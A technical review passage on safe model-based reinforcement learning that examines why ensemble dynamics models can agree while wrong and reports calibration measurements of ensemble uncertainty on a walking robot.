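*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) extends the ellipsoid planning of Koller and colleagues to ensembles. Each of five networks predicts its own tube, a sequence of ellipsoids around the planned path. The planner looks for the smallest change to the agent's proposed action that makes every tube stay within the constraints and end in a known safe region. If no such change exists, the agent continues with its previous plan.

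The width of each tube comes from the noise its network predicts, and disagreement between the networks appears as distance between the tubes. When one network's path bends towards a wall, the plan has to keep that tube away from the wall as well. The safety argument assumes that the true state always lies in or between the tubes. Gronauer and colleagues call the need for an accurate model a very strong assumption, because the model can be accurate only where there are data.

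They tested the method on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, over five seeds. It caused significantly fewer violations than other methods overall, though one other method did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, reduced the remaining violations by about another factor of ten, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. Since the planner stayed the same, this suggests that many of the earlier violations came from errors that the five tubes did not cover.

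In most cases, the planner failed to find an acceptable plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case with the arm it failed in about 39%. After too many consecutive failures, the algorithm replaces the hard constraints with large penalties, which discourage the agent from entering forbidden regions but no longer rule it out.

### Uncertain states in latent world models

Robots that work from camera images can use a latent world model, which predicts changes in a compressed internal state, the latent state, as in ActSafe's image experiments. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier learns which latent states are failures, and the algorithm then computes a safety value

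$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative in a failure state and $z'$ is the predicted next state. A negative value means that the robot will fail even if it acts as safely as possible. The latent state in one experiment had 544 dimensions, so reinforcement learning inside the world model has to approximate $V$.

The world model may predict an escape that cannot happen. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered one dangerous area. When they simulated the car driving into that area, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. A filter based on this prediction would let the car drive in.

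Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble to predict the next latent state and computes an uncertainty score $u$ from the members' disagreement. It then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(u_{\max} - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. If the classifier gives a safe value of 0.8 but $u$ is 0.5 against a threshold of 0.3, then with $\kappa = 1$ the result is −0.2, and the state counts as a failure. The filter therefore steers away from it several steps ahead. The score depends on the current state and action, because the predicted next state can look entirely ordinary, as it did with the car.

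Seo and colleagues choose the threshold so that a set share of familiar transitions, such as 95%, falls below it. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter catches unfamiliar transitions. A score of pure random noise could be calibrated the same way, and 95% of dangerous unfamiliar transitions would then fall below the threshold too. Seo and colleagues found that the filter prevented failures effectively in three camera-based tasks, including the block-stacking game Jenga with a robot arm, even though the training data covered few of the possible accidents.

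Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) tested UNISafe in a setting where the first premise is false. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated car trajectories, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty score stayed low throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Two other latent filters behaved similarly in this test.

The slippery zone is a hard case for any ensemble because the environment changed after training. The members agreed because they had all learned the same outdated dynamics from plenty of data. No measure of missing data can reveal such a change before the car enters the zone. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image and becomes more cautious as the difference grows. It steered the car away in time. This approach requires the car to have enough room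 to react after the first errors appear, which it might not have if the slippery patch began at the edge of a cliff.

A latent filter can be too optimistic even without such a change. In a block-pouring task in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), an ordinary latent filter overestimated safety and intervened too late, even with about 3,000 training trajectories, some of which contained failures. The paper instead proposes planning against adverse disturbances in the latent state.

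The compression can also hide a danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites evidence that these filters fail when the latent state lacks the information that safety depends on. If the encoder gave a dry road and an icy one the same latent state, every ensemble member would receive the same input for both, so their agreement would not indicate which road the car was on.

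### Initial data, slow growth and the threshold

All these methods need a safe starting point. CRABS begins with a safe policy that earns little reward, and Gronauer and colleagues use 8,000 steps from a simple stabilising controller. Dyna-SAuR needs more data because its filter evaluates large groups of actions at once, so the model must be accurate for many actions at each state. Its requirement rose from 30,000 steps with one action dimension to 4 million with six, although the more complex dynamics of Walker probably contributed.

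Expansion is also slower in high dimensions. The certain set grew far beyond the initial data on the cart task but less on Walker, where reward was high but stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues call this a limitation of their approach. Expansion may be slower on Walker partly because it gets less new data relative to its initial dataset and needs more. Each iteration adds 40,000 steps, which more than doubles the cart's initial dataset but adds only 1% to Walker's. If a region grows by 10% along every dimension, keeping the same density of data takes 1.6 times as many points with the cart's five state and action dimensions, and about nine times as many with Walker's 23. Real movements fill only a small part of that space, so the true factor for Walker is probably lower.

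Engineers mostly set the thresholds by rules of thumb. Dyna-SAuR derives its thresholds from the current model's training data, so they adapt to each model but are not based on how much error the task can tolerate. It also ends a rollout when the accumulated entropy crosses a second threshold. This carries no penalty, so the filter does not learn to avoid uncertainty that builds up gradually.

To choose a threshold for safety, engineers would start from the permitted failure probability. To keep the probability of failure within 100 steps below 5%, with 1% already allowed in the model, $\varepsilon$ could be at most 0.04%. They would then need to find an uncertainty level below which the model's error never exceeds that figure, and check it again whenever the certain set grew. Dyna-SAuR already collects some of the necessary data, because each iteration records what happened in states that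 the latest model had classified as certain.

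## Why ensembles can agree and be wrong far from the data

Keeping the agent where the ensemble's members agree protects it only if the model is accurate there. Members can agree on a wrong prediction for several unrelated reasons, and some of these reasons would remain with a thousand members or with far more data.

### Dry-road predictions on a wet road

Suppose the five networks in the braking example were trained only on data from dry roads, and the car now approaches an obstacle on a wet one. They still predict 18.2, 18.9, 19.3, 19.8 and 20.8 metres, with a mean of 19.4 metres and a spread of 0.87 metres. But the water has cut the braking force by about a third, so the car needs 30 metres to stop.

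The error of 10.6 metres is about 12 times the spread. The mean plus two spreads is 21.1 metres, so a rule based on that number accepts the manoeuvre when the obstacle is 25 metres away. The worst-member rule accepts it too, and even six spreads give only 24.6 metres. A multiplier of 13 would cover the error, but the dry-road data give no reason to choose 13, and on dry roads it would require 31 metres of clear road for a stop that takes about 19. On ice, where the car might need 60 metres, the multiplier would have to be 47.

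Engineers call an error that affects all redundant parts of a system at once a common-mode error. Write the error of member $b$ as

$$e_b = m + \varepsilon_b,$$

where $m$ is the average error of all the networks that the training procedure could produce, and $\varepsilon_b$ is the member's own deviation from that average. The spread depends only on the $\varepsilon_b$. Adding members averages out the $\varepsilon_b$ but leaves $m$ unchanged, so a thousand members would give a very precise estimate of the wrong stopping distance.

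### Why separately trained networks extrapolate alike

Ensemble members with the same architecture, training method and data tend to continue the same trends outside the data. Suppose all braking tests took place at 10 to 12 metres per second, where the stopping distance rises almost linearly from 7.1 to 10.3 metres. Networks built from rectified linear units, a standard choice, are piecewise linear. If they all continue at the slope they learned, they predict about 29 metres at 24 metres per second. The true distance is 41 metres, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Different random starts might change the slope slightly, and the spread of their predictions would reflect only those changes.

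*Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) distinguishes several meanings of extrapolation, including that an input lies outside the training data and that a prediction depends strongly on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. Ensembles detect dependence on the seed. The straight-line prediction at 24 metres per second is an extrapolation in the first sense, but it hardly depends on the seed. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the spread of the ensemble's predictions doesn't depend on the recorded outcomes.

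*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with its training inputs. The ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to make different predictions for it, and engineers have to test whether they do.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks from different random starts to predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash, using 85 simulations that differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. For comparison, a single network of the same design made 50 predictions per crash, with some of its units randomly switched off each time. The single network's intervals contained the true displacement of a key point on the beam at every time step of all five test crashes. Chavare reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and therefore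 questions whether deep ensembles should be the default way to measure uncertainty in such models. This is only weak evidence about dynamics models, because there were only five tests and these networks predict a whole crash at once instead of one step at a time.

### Members built on the same layers

In many ensembles, the members share most of their layers to save computation and differ only in the last few. In the walking-robot model that Singh tested, all five members share one recurrent trunk, which summarises recent states and actions. Singh points out that the members can disagree only about what the trunk passes to them, and cites earlier work showing that members of such ensembles disagree less than they should.

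The reason is easiest to see when each member is linear in the trunk's output. Suppose the trunk converts a state and action into a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and member $b$ predicts $w_b^\top \phi(s,a)$. Then

$$\sigma_n^2(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\, \Sigma\, \phi(s,a),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the members' weights. An error in the features themselves reaches every member, and $\Sigma$ does not reflect it.

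Latent safety filters often have a similar structure. Seo and colleagues train a latent dynamics model, freeze it, and train five or ten ensemble members on the latent transitions it produces. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), ten networks learn to reproduce the frozen model's predictions. Wherever they succeed, they agree with each other even if the frozen model is wrong. The paper treats large disagreement only as a heuristic sign that data are scarce, which seems reasonable, but the ten networks provide no independent check on the frozen model.

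### Errors that more data would not remove

Wet-road data would correct the predictions in the braking example only if the networks had an input for water on the road. Suppose they have no such input and half of all recorded stops took place on wet roads. For the same input, the car needs 19.4 metres to stop half the time and 30 metres the other half. Each network minimises its loss by predicting 24.7 metres with a noise standard deviation of about 5.3 metres. More data shrink the spread between the networks towards zero, but their mean prediction remains 5.3 metres too long on dry roads and 5.3 metres too short on wet roads.

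This is misspecification, meaning the true dynamics are not among the functions the networks can learn from their inputs. Unlike epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, it would not shrink with more data of the same kind.

In this case the predicted noise does reveal the problem, and a planner that uses it will leave more room. But the planner draws the road surface independently at every step, so the effects partly cancel over a long rollout, even though a real road can stay wet the whole way.

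Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use the standard decomposition of expected squared error to argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. For a network $\hat f$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\hat f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\hat f(x).$$

The middle term is the squared bias, the square of the common-mode error $m$. An ensemble estimates only the variance. If its members differ only in random initialization and data order, it also misses the part of the variance that comes from which dataset was collected. Jiménez and colleagues count the bias as epistemic uncertainty because a better model would reduce it.

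In one example, an ensemble was trained on a curve with fast oscillations and almost no noise on the left, and a smooth shape on the right. Regularisation, which discourages networks from fitting complicated functions, kept the members from following the oscillations. Their noise estimates rose to account for the error, but the spread of their predictions stayed low. This happened within the range of the training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have caught it.

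Contact causes similar errors in robots. Suppose a block slides towards a wall at 2 metres per second and bounces back at the same speed. Near the wall, a millimetre's difference in position determines whether its next velocity is +2 or −2. Networks that smooth over this jump might all predict a velocity close to zero, an error of about 2 metres per second with almost no spread between them. Unlike the error from the missing sensor, this one can shrink with enough data near the wall, because a large network can approximate a jump very closely. Jiménez and colleagues therefore emphasise the bias from finite data and regularisation more than functions that networks cannot represent.

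### A cost model that has seen no crashes

An accurate dynamics model doesn't help if the agent misjudges the cost of the predicted states. If the data contain no violations, every ensemble member can learn to predict zero cost everywhere, as in the cliff example.

A single recorded crash can make a large difference to an ensemble trained with bootstrap resampling. Each resample omits any given transition with about 37% probability, so on average about two of the five members train without the crash and three train with it. The two groups are then likely to differ in their predictions for similar states. If the data contain no crash, all five members train without one.

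Taking the most pessimistic member has the same limitation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses an ensemble of cost critics, networks that estimate the total future cost of an action. The method computes a margin by subtracting the highest estimate from the remaining budget, and makes actions with negative margins less likely. If the remaining budget is 10 and the highest estimate is 5, the margin is 5, even if the true future cost is 12. Training ends before deployment, so the critics cannot learn from a violation they failed to predict.

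Kwon and colleagues call the margin a "soft risk signal rather than a hard certificate". Their lower bound on the next step's margin subtracts one term for the critics' errors and another for errors in the predicted latent state. Neither term depends on how much the critics disagree. The signal was still useful in their experiments. After a short adaptation period, average episode cost was no higher than the baseline's on any of five benchmarks.

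### What a search for low cost and low spread finds

Ensemble members may rarely agree on wrong predictions for plans chosen at random, but model exploitation leads a planner towards plans where they do. With a spread penalty, the search favours plans with low predicted cost and low spread, including plans whose cost is underestimated and whose spread is too low to reflect the error.

Suppose 1,000 fast plans each have a true cost of 26, above the budget of 25. The model's cost predictions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The ensemble's spread is correctly 2 for 900 of the plans, but for the other 100 the members agree too closely and the spread is only 0.5. The planner accepts a plan if its predicted cost plus the penalty weight times its spread is at most 25. The table shows how many of these dangerous plans it accepts on average.

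| Penalty weight | Accepted of 900 with correct spread | Accepted of 100 with understated spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 31 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | practically 0 | 7 |
| 8 | practically 0 | 0.6 |

The penalty helps, since a weight of 2 cuts accepted plans from 309 to 22. But plans with understated spread make up almost three quarters of those accepted, though they are only a tenth of the candidates. At a weight of 4, nearly all the accepted plans have understated spread.

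With a weight of 2, the penalised cost underestimates the true cost of every plan the planner accepts, since those plans have a true cost of 26 and a penalised cost of at most 25. A test on random plans would not reveal this, because the penalised cost is at least as high as the true cost for about 95% of the 1,000 random plans.

The problem gets worse if the planner also minimises penalised cost, because the plan it chooses then usually comes from the 100, with a predicted cost of about 21 and a penalised cost of about 22. Its true cost is ten spreads above the prediction. Real plans resemble one another, so their errors are correlated, and 1,000 of them offer fewer chances for a mistake than 1,000 independent plans would. But a planner that replans at every step may evaluate far more than 1,000 plans in an episode.

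### States at the edge of reach

Many offline methods limit the agent's exposure to model errors by starting each simulated rollout from a recorded state and ending it after a few steps, before the agent has moved far from the data. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) shows that these short rollouts can create errors that no measure of dynamics uncertainty detects.

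These methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each simulated step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, they adjust the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's action in $s'$. Suppose rollouts last $k$ steps, and no policy can reach some state in fewer than $k$. This state can appear only at the end of a rollout, as $s'$. Its estimated value affects the estimates for earlier states, but the agent never tries an action from it, so nothing corrects that value. The policy then moves towards whichever of these edge-of-reach states have the most overestimated values. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps, about 90% of an error at the edge carries back to the start of the rollout.

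Sims and colleagues tested whether model error is the main problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. If so, scores should have risen. With no model error, the uncertainty penalties in MOPO and similar methods are zero, so these methods all reduce to the same procedure. Its score fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on a two-legged walking dataset and from 106.6 to 17.2 on a one-legged hopping dataset. On half-cheetah, the score fell only from 74.6 to 72.2 on one dataset and did not fall on another, so the collapse depends on the task.

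They also built a simple environment in which a point moves on a plane. When they used the true dynamics but cut rollouts from 30 steps to 10, the estimated values grew without limit and the policy ignored the reward. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training, solved the problem.

Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties mostly help by accident, because dynamics uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The usual penalties correlate with disagreement among value functions, which supports this but does not show how much of the benefit comes from each source. The simulated rewards are stronger evidence. Without a penalty, value estimates on the walking task grew so large that rewards of about $10^8$ would have been needed to explain them, but the simulated rewards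 stayed below 10.

The paper's own method, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. With the true dynamics, it scored 103.5 on the walking dataset and 101.6 on the hopping dataset. RAVL is also an ensemble method, so it works only if the value functions disagree at the edge, as they did in the simple environment.

Sims and colleagues studied reward, but the same mechanism should affect a learned estimate of future cost and move the policy towards states whose cost is underestimated. If the estimate is 0 at an edge-of-reach state with a true future cost of 20, the predicted cost ten steps earlier is about 18 too low. The dynamics model's spread could correctly be zero along the whole rollout, so a penalty on that spread would not cover the error at any weight. Planners such as PETS avoid this problem because they don't learn a value function, but they ignore any cost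 beyond their planning horizon.

### When disagreement does rise

The usual argument for ensembles is that training pushes the members to agree where there are data and leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Eisele and colleagues make the same assumption for Dyna-SAuR. This assumption is often correct, but recent tests outside the training distribution give mixed results.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and prediction error on the cheetah task. For five predictors that share a frozen image encoder, the correlation was 0.68 in situations typical of a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in situations produced by random behaviour. Unfamiliar starting situations and unfamiliar later actions each weakened the correlation.

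Two other kinds of world model did better in tests that also varied both factors, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. In those tests, disagreement ranked errors better than distance from the training data did, and slightly better than a fixed formula combining the two. So disagreement can remain informative on unfamiliar inputs, but engineers cannot assume that it will for a new model, and even disagreement that ranks errors well may be too small to bound them.

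*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble that predicts physical states with recurrent state space models, the latent models in ActSafe's image experiments. When started from unfamiliar states, the physical-state ensemble produced unstable predictions, while the latent model's rollouts drifted back to familiar regions of the latent space. Disagreement fell there, although the predicted physical state still differed from the real one. A filter that checks disagreement at each step could therefore fail to flag the rest of such a rollout. When the familiar region also had high reward, the model overestimated the return.

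This test is weaker evidence for the physical-state ensemble than it looks. Berger and colleagues chose that model's unfamiliar rollouts for the high average disagreement among its members, so the test could not detect cases in which the members agreed but were wrong. They also describe this part of the analysis as qualitative.

Methods that collect data as they go rely less on extrapolation. *Learning Barrier Certificates* argues that its model needs to be accurate only near states the agent has already visited, because each round of data reduces the errors there before the certified region grows again.

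This process also corrects shared errors, provided that the agent survives them and the model has the inputs it needs. If the wet road is clear for 40 metres, the car stops after 30 and records a transition that contradicts the predictions of all five networks. If an obstacle is 25 metres away, the car crashes before it can record its full stopping distance. Engineers could test the first wet stop where there is plenty of room, but they would have to recognise the wet road as a new condition themselves, because the ensemble's spread would still be 0.87 metres.

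## Measurements of ensemble uncertainty in dynamics models

Researchers can check an ensemble's uncertainty only where they know the true next state. In a simulator, they can place the environment in any state, execute an action and observe the result. With recorded data, they can check only the transitions the robot made. They usually use correlation to test whether the uncertainty ranks errors correctly, and coverage to test whether it is the right size.

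### Six penalties on two simulated robots

Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six uncertainty measures that algorithms such as MOPO subtract from reward (*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with datasets that ranged from random to expert behaviour. In one test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and checked its one-step predictions on the others, which came from different policies.

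In another test, aimed at model exploitation, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty and picked those whose predicted return most exceeded their true return. They then replayed each simulated state and action in the real simulator and compared its next state with the model's.

Each cell in the table gives two correlations with the squared prediction error. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, and the second is Pearson's, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line.

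| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise that any member predicts | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest distance between two members' means | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation, including noise | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
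| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The sixth measure, the ensemble variance, did about as well as the standard deviation.

The last two measures in the table were nearly useless on HalfCheetah. The other three ranked errors fairly well and performed similarly, even though MOPO's measure, in the first row, ignores disagreement between the members' means. A likely reason is that these simulators have no noise. The "noise" a network learns there is its own typical prediction error, which carries some of the same information as disagreement.

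When the policies exploited the model, the rank correlation of the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah but did not fall on Hopper. Lu and colleagues call the HalfCheetah result relatively poor and conclude that penalties need to get better at detecting the errors that arise in practice. The lower figure matters more for safety because planners also exploit the model.

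The errors along a simulated rollout came in spikes instead of growing steadily, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detected spikes. With spikes defined as the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for a spike than for an ordinary transition about 93% of the time. Its average precision was 0.25, so roughly three quarters of the transitions it flagged were not spikes, averaged over detection thresholds. Flagging transitions at random would have scored about 0.01.

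The same measure was worse at detecting transitions far from the training data. It could be low there, which Lu and colleagues see as a possible advantage, since a model may generalise well to unfamiliar states. The certain set in methods such as Dyna-SAuR can grow only because uncertainty can be low in such states.

The number of ensemble members had no consistent effect. Adding members sometimes improved the rank correlation but worsened the linear correlation, and the best number depended on the robot, the dataset and the measure. The best penalty weight varied even more. Where automatic tuning chose the ensemble standard deviation, the weight ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 across six datasets. Part of that range comes from differences in reward and rollout length, but the range suggests that engineers can't reuse one task's weight on another.

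These correlations would be the same if every penalty were a hundred times too small, so they cannot determine the multiplier $\beta$ in a safety bound.

### Ranking errors on a walking robot

Singh measured both order and size using the Robotic World Model, a dynamics model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Li, Krause and Hutter built the model and later added a five-member ensemble. Their code subtracts the ensemble's spread from the reward. They released the code, a trained model and ten 20-second episodes of the robot walking on flat ground, recorded at 50 time steps per second.

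The ten episodes provide 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The model takes the first 32 steps of each as history and predicts the other 368, feeding its own predictions back in as input. In the results below, a figure for 100 steps pools all predictions from step 1 to step 100. Coverage counts each of the state's 45 dimensions separately.

The spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with total absolute error at 100 steps. Errors tend to grow along a rollout, so the step count would also correlate with them, but the spread did better than the count at every horizon from 8 steps on. On 70 shorter trajectories, the spread also did better than the size of the model's predicted change at each step, another signal that requires no extra computation. The planned test of this comparison over 368 steps was inconclusive.

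Part of the correlation between ensemble spread and prediction error comes from differences between trajectories. Over 368 steps, the linear correlation was 0.61. It fell to 0.42 once Singh removed each trajectory's average and the trend that all trajectories share, and at 8 and 32 steps the data could not establish that any correlation remained. So the spread is better at identifying difficult trajectories than at finding the moment when a given prediction goes wrong. This is a problem for methods that end a rollout when uncertainty crosses a threshold, because they depend on finding that moment.

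The high correlation was also measured under easy conditions. All the data come from one gait under one policy, and no planner had searched the model for favourable errors. Lu and colleagues found lower correlations when policies exploited the model, and Vakalis found almost no correlation in situations produced by random behaviour.

### Coverage from one step to 368

The ensemble's spread was far too small at every horizon. The table gives results for the released model. If the errors were normally distributed and the spread equaled their standard deviation, 68% of errors would fall within one spread and 95% within two.

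| Steps predicted | Errors within one spread | Errors within two spreads | Factor needed for 68% within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 10–12 |
| 32 | 7% | 14% | 16–19 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 9.3% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 42 |

Both Gaussian process experiments on pendulums used a multiplier of 2. With this ensemble, the same multiplier would leave 70% of one-step errors outside the bound.

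The factor grows with the horizon partly because the error accumulates over a rollout and the spread does not. The spread does not accumulate because the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member. The first row is the fairest test of the spread as a one-step penalty, since no error has accumulated from earlier steps.

Singh also compared squared one-step errors with the squared errors that the spread implies. The ratio would be 1 if the spread were correct, but it was 174 for the released model (95% interval 82 to 255). The square root of 174 is about 13, twice the factor of 6.6 in the table. It is larger because squaring gives the few largest errors most of the weight, whereas the factor of 6.6 reflects typical errors. A safety margin has to cover the largest errors, so 6.6 understates the factor it would need.

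A one-step error can exceed the ensemble spread for reasons other than missing data. One is misspecification, which *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls model inadequacy. Noise in the recorded next states could also contribute, but Li, Krause and Hutter describe the randomness in their environment as small. If they are right, noise explains little of the gap.

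### Separate networks and separate rollouts

In the released model, all five members share layers that hold 89% of each member's parameters. To find out how much this sharing matters, Singh also trained ensembles with the same shared design and ensembles of five complete, independently trained networks. The table compares both kinds with the released model, when every member continues from the average prediction and when each continues from its own.

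| Ensemble of five | Squared error relative to what the spread implies, one step | Coverage at 100 steps, average fed back | Coverage at 100 steps, separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 174 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Shared layers, retrained | 7.6 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Independent networks | 2.6 | 15% | 60% |
| Correct value | 1 | 68% | 68% |

The first row uses all 20 trajectories, which may have been in the released model's training data. The other two rows use only four trajectories, from two episodes that Singh kept out of training, so the intervals are rough. In a larger test that held out each episode once, coverage with separate rollouts was 42% for models with shared layers and 48% for ensembles of three independent networks.

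Independent networks roughly halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps. About 70% of that improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from a larger spread and the rest from a more accurate average. However, the independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh shrank its networks to match, the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8, an improvement too small to confirm with a test on four trajectories. The shared layers probably account for some of the missing spread, but how much is uncertain.

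Rolling out each member separately helped more. This lets a member's own bias accumulate from step to step, as in PETS when each particle keeps one member for the whole trajectory. On the released model, separate rollouts reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps from 33 to roughly 2.4, closing about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap includes any error the members share.

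The ratio of error to spread was 174 for the released model but 7.6 for a model of the same design that Singh trained. Their one-step errors were about equally small, so most of the difference must come from the released model's much smaller spread. Nobody outside the original team knows which data produced the released model. Engineers who measure this ratio for one ensemble therefore learn little about the ratio for another with the same architecture.

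### Why the learned variance collapsed

Each network in the Robotic World Model also predicts a standard deviation $s$ for the noise, as in PETS. In the released model, $s$ was 1,827 times smaller than the average one-step error because of the training loss.

The PETS loss penalises a network that predicts too little noise. The released code instead draws a random prediction $\mu + s\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and takes its squared distance from the true outcome $y$. The average over $\epsilon$ is

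$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + s\epsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + s^2.$$

Any positive $s$ only increases this loss. The best value is zero, however noisy the environment is.

Singh confirmed this on artificial data whose noise varied by a factor of 25 across the inputs. With the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and almost constant. With the PETS loss, which the released code contains but does not use, the typical predicted noise was within about 2% of the true level, but the networks still recovered only a small part of the variation between inputs. Li, Krause and Hutter had taken the low predicted noise as a sign that their environment had little randomness. That may be true, but networks trained with the released loss would have predicted almost no noise in any environment.

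The collapse in predicted variance does not affect the penalty here, since the code computes it from the spread between the members' means. But it would make a penalty that uses predicted noise, as MOPO's does, useless by shrinking it towards zero everywhere. The problem seems to be rare, as Singh found only one repository with a loss that allows it, and only as an option, among ten public repositories with the same kind of noise output. A reader might still miss the problem, because a paper can mention a predicted variance without saying that nothing in training keeps it above zero.

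### Rescaling by horizon

Singh scaled the released model's spread to correct it, choosing the factor on nine episodes and measuring coverage on the tenth, with each episode held out in turn.

| Steps predicted | Within one spread, one-step factor used throughout | Within one spread, separate factor for each horizon | Within two spreads, separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
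| 8 | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |

A single scaling factor works only at the horizon where engineers fit it. Using a separate factor for each horizon restores coverage within one spread, but at 100 steps only about 84% of errors then lie within two spreads, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. Large errors are therefore more common than the rescaled spread implies, and these are the errors most likely to cause a constraint violation.

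In the one-step result, more than one error in eight exceeded two rescaled spreads, or about 13 original spreads. This gives an idea of how large $\beta$ would have to be for the well-calibrated condition to hold.

These figures may also be too favourable, because the released model may have been trained on all ten episodes. Singh repeated the test with models that were not trained on the test episodes. Across all five training splits combined, coverage within one spread at 100 steps was 67%, close to the target. However, only 72 of the 180 individual combinations of model, test data and horizon came within the chosen tolerance.

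Factors fitted to the released model did not work for the retrained ones, or vice versa. This complicates safe exploration, because an agent that retrains its ensemble after every episode might need new factors each time, and fitting them requires held-out data.

### What Li, Krause and Hutter claimed

The tests are less damaging to the original work than the coverage figures suggest. Singh says that Li, Krause and Hutter never claimed that their spread gives a calibrated interval. They claimed that disagreement follows the trend of the prediction error and can therefore serve as a measure of trust, and the rank correlations support this. They also disclosed that the members share layers. A penalty on reward also doesn't need an exact scale.

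The loss function contradicts their claim that the learned variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. A later version of their paper adds that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", but this does not hold for the rollout in the released evaluation code. Singh did not test the different rollout used to train policies, which has one ensemble member for each simulated environment.

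The first author answered some of the questions. He confirmed that the penalty was meant to be a standard deviation, although the paper's formula gives a variance, and that the learned noise was reported for analysis only. He also said that the released repository is several revisions away from the setup that trained the released model. This could explain why the model predicts a lower variance than the public code could have reached in any of the stated training lengths. Singh also reported a fault in the evaluation code, which feeds the model each action one step late, but had received no answer by the time of submission. The measurements above use the corrected timing.

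The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It covers one robot, one gait and one dataset, which is only 0.13% the size of the original training data. Its main strength is that Singh fixed nearly all the decision rules before seeing the data they applied to, and reported the results that went against expectations. The study doesn't train a policy, so it doesn't measure how much harm the small spread does. A policy trained with a well-chosen penalty weight might still perform well on this robot.

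### When rollouts overstate the randomness

The estimated uncertainty can also be too large, depending on how the algorithm rolls the ensemble forward. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) trained an ensemble on a one-dimensional random walk, then simulated paths by drawing a random member at every step, as one version of PETS does. The simulated paths spread much more widely than the real ones.

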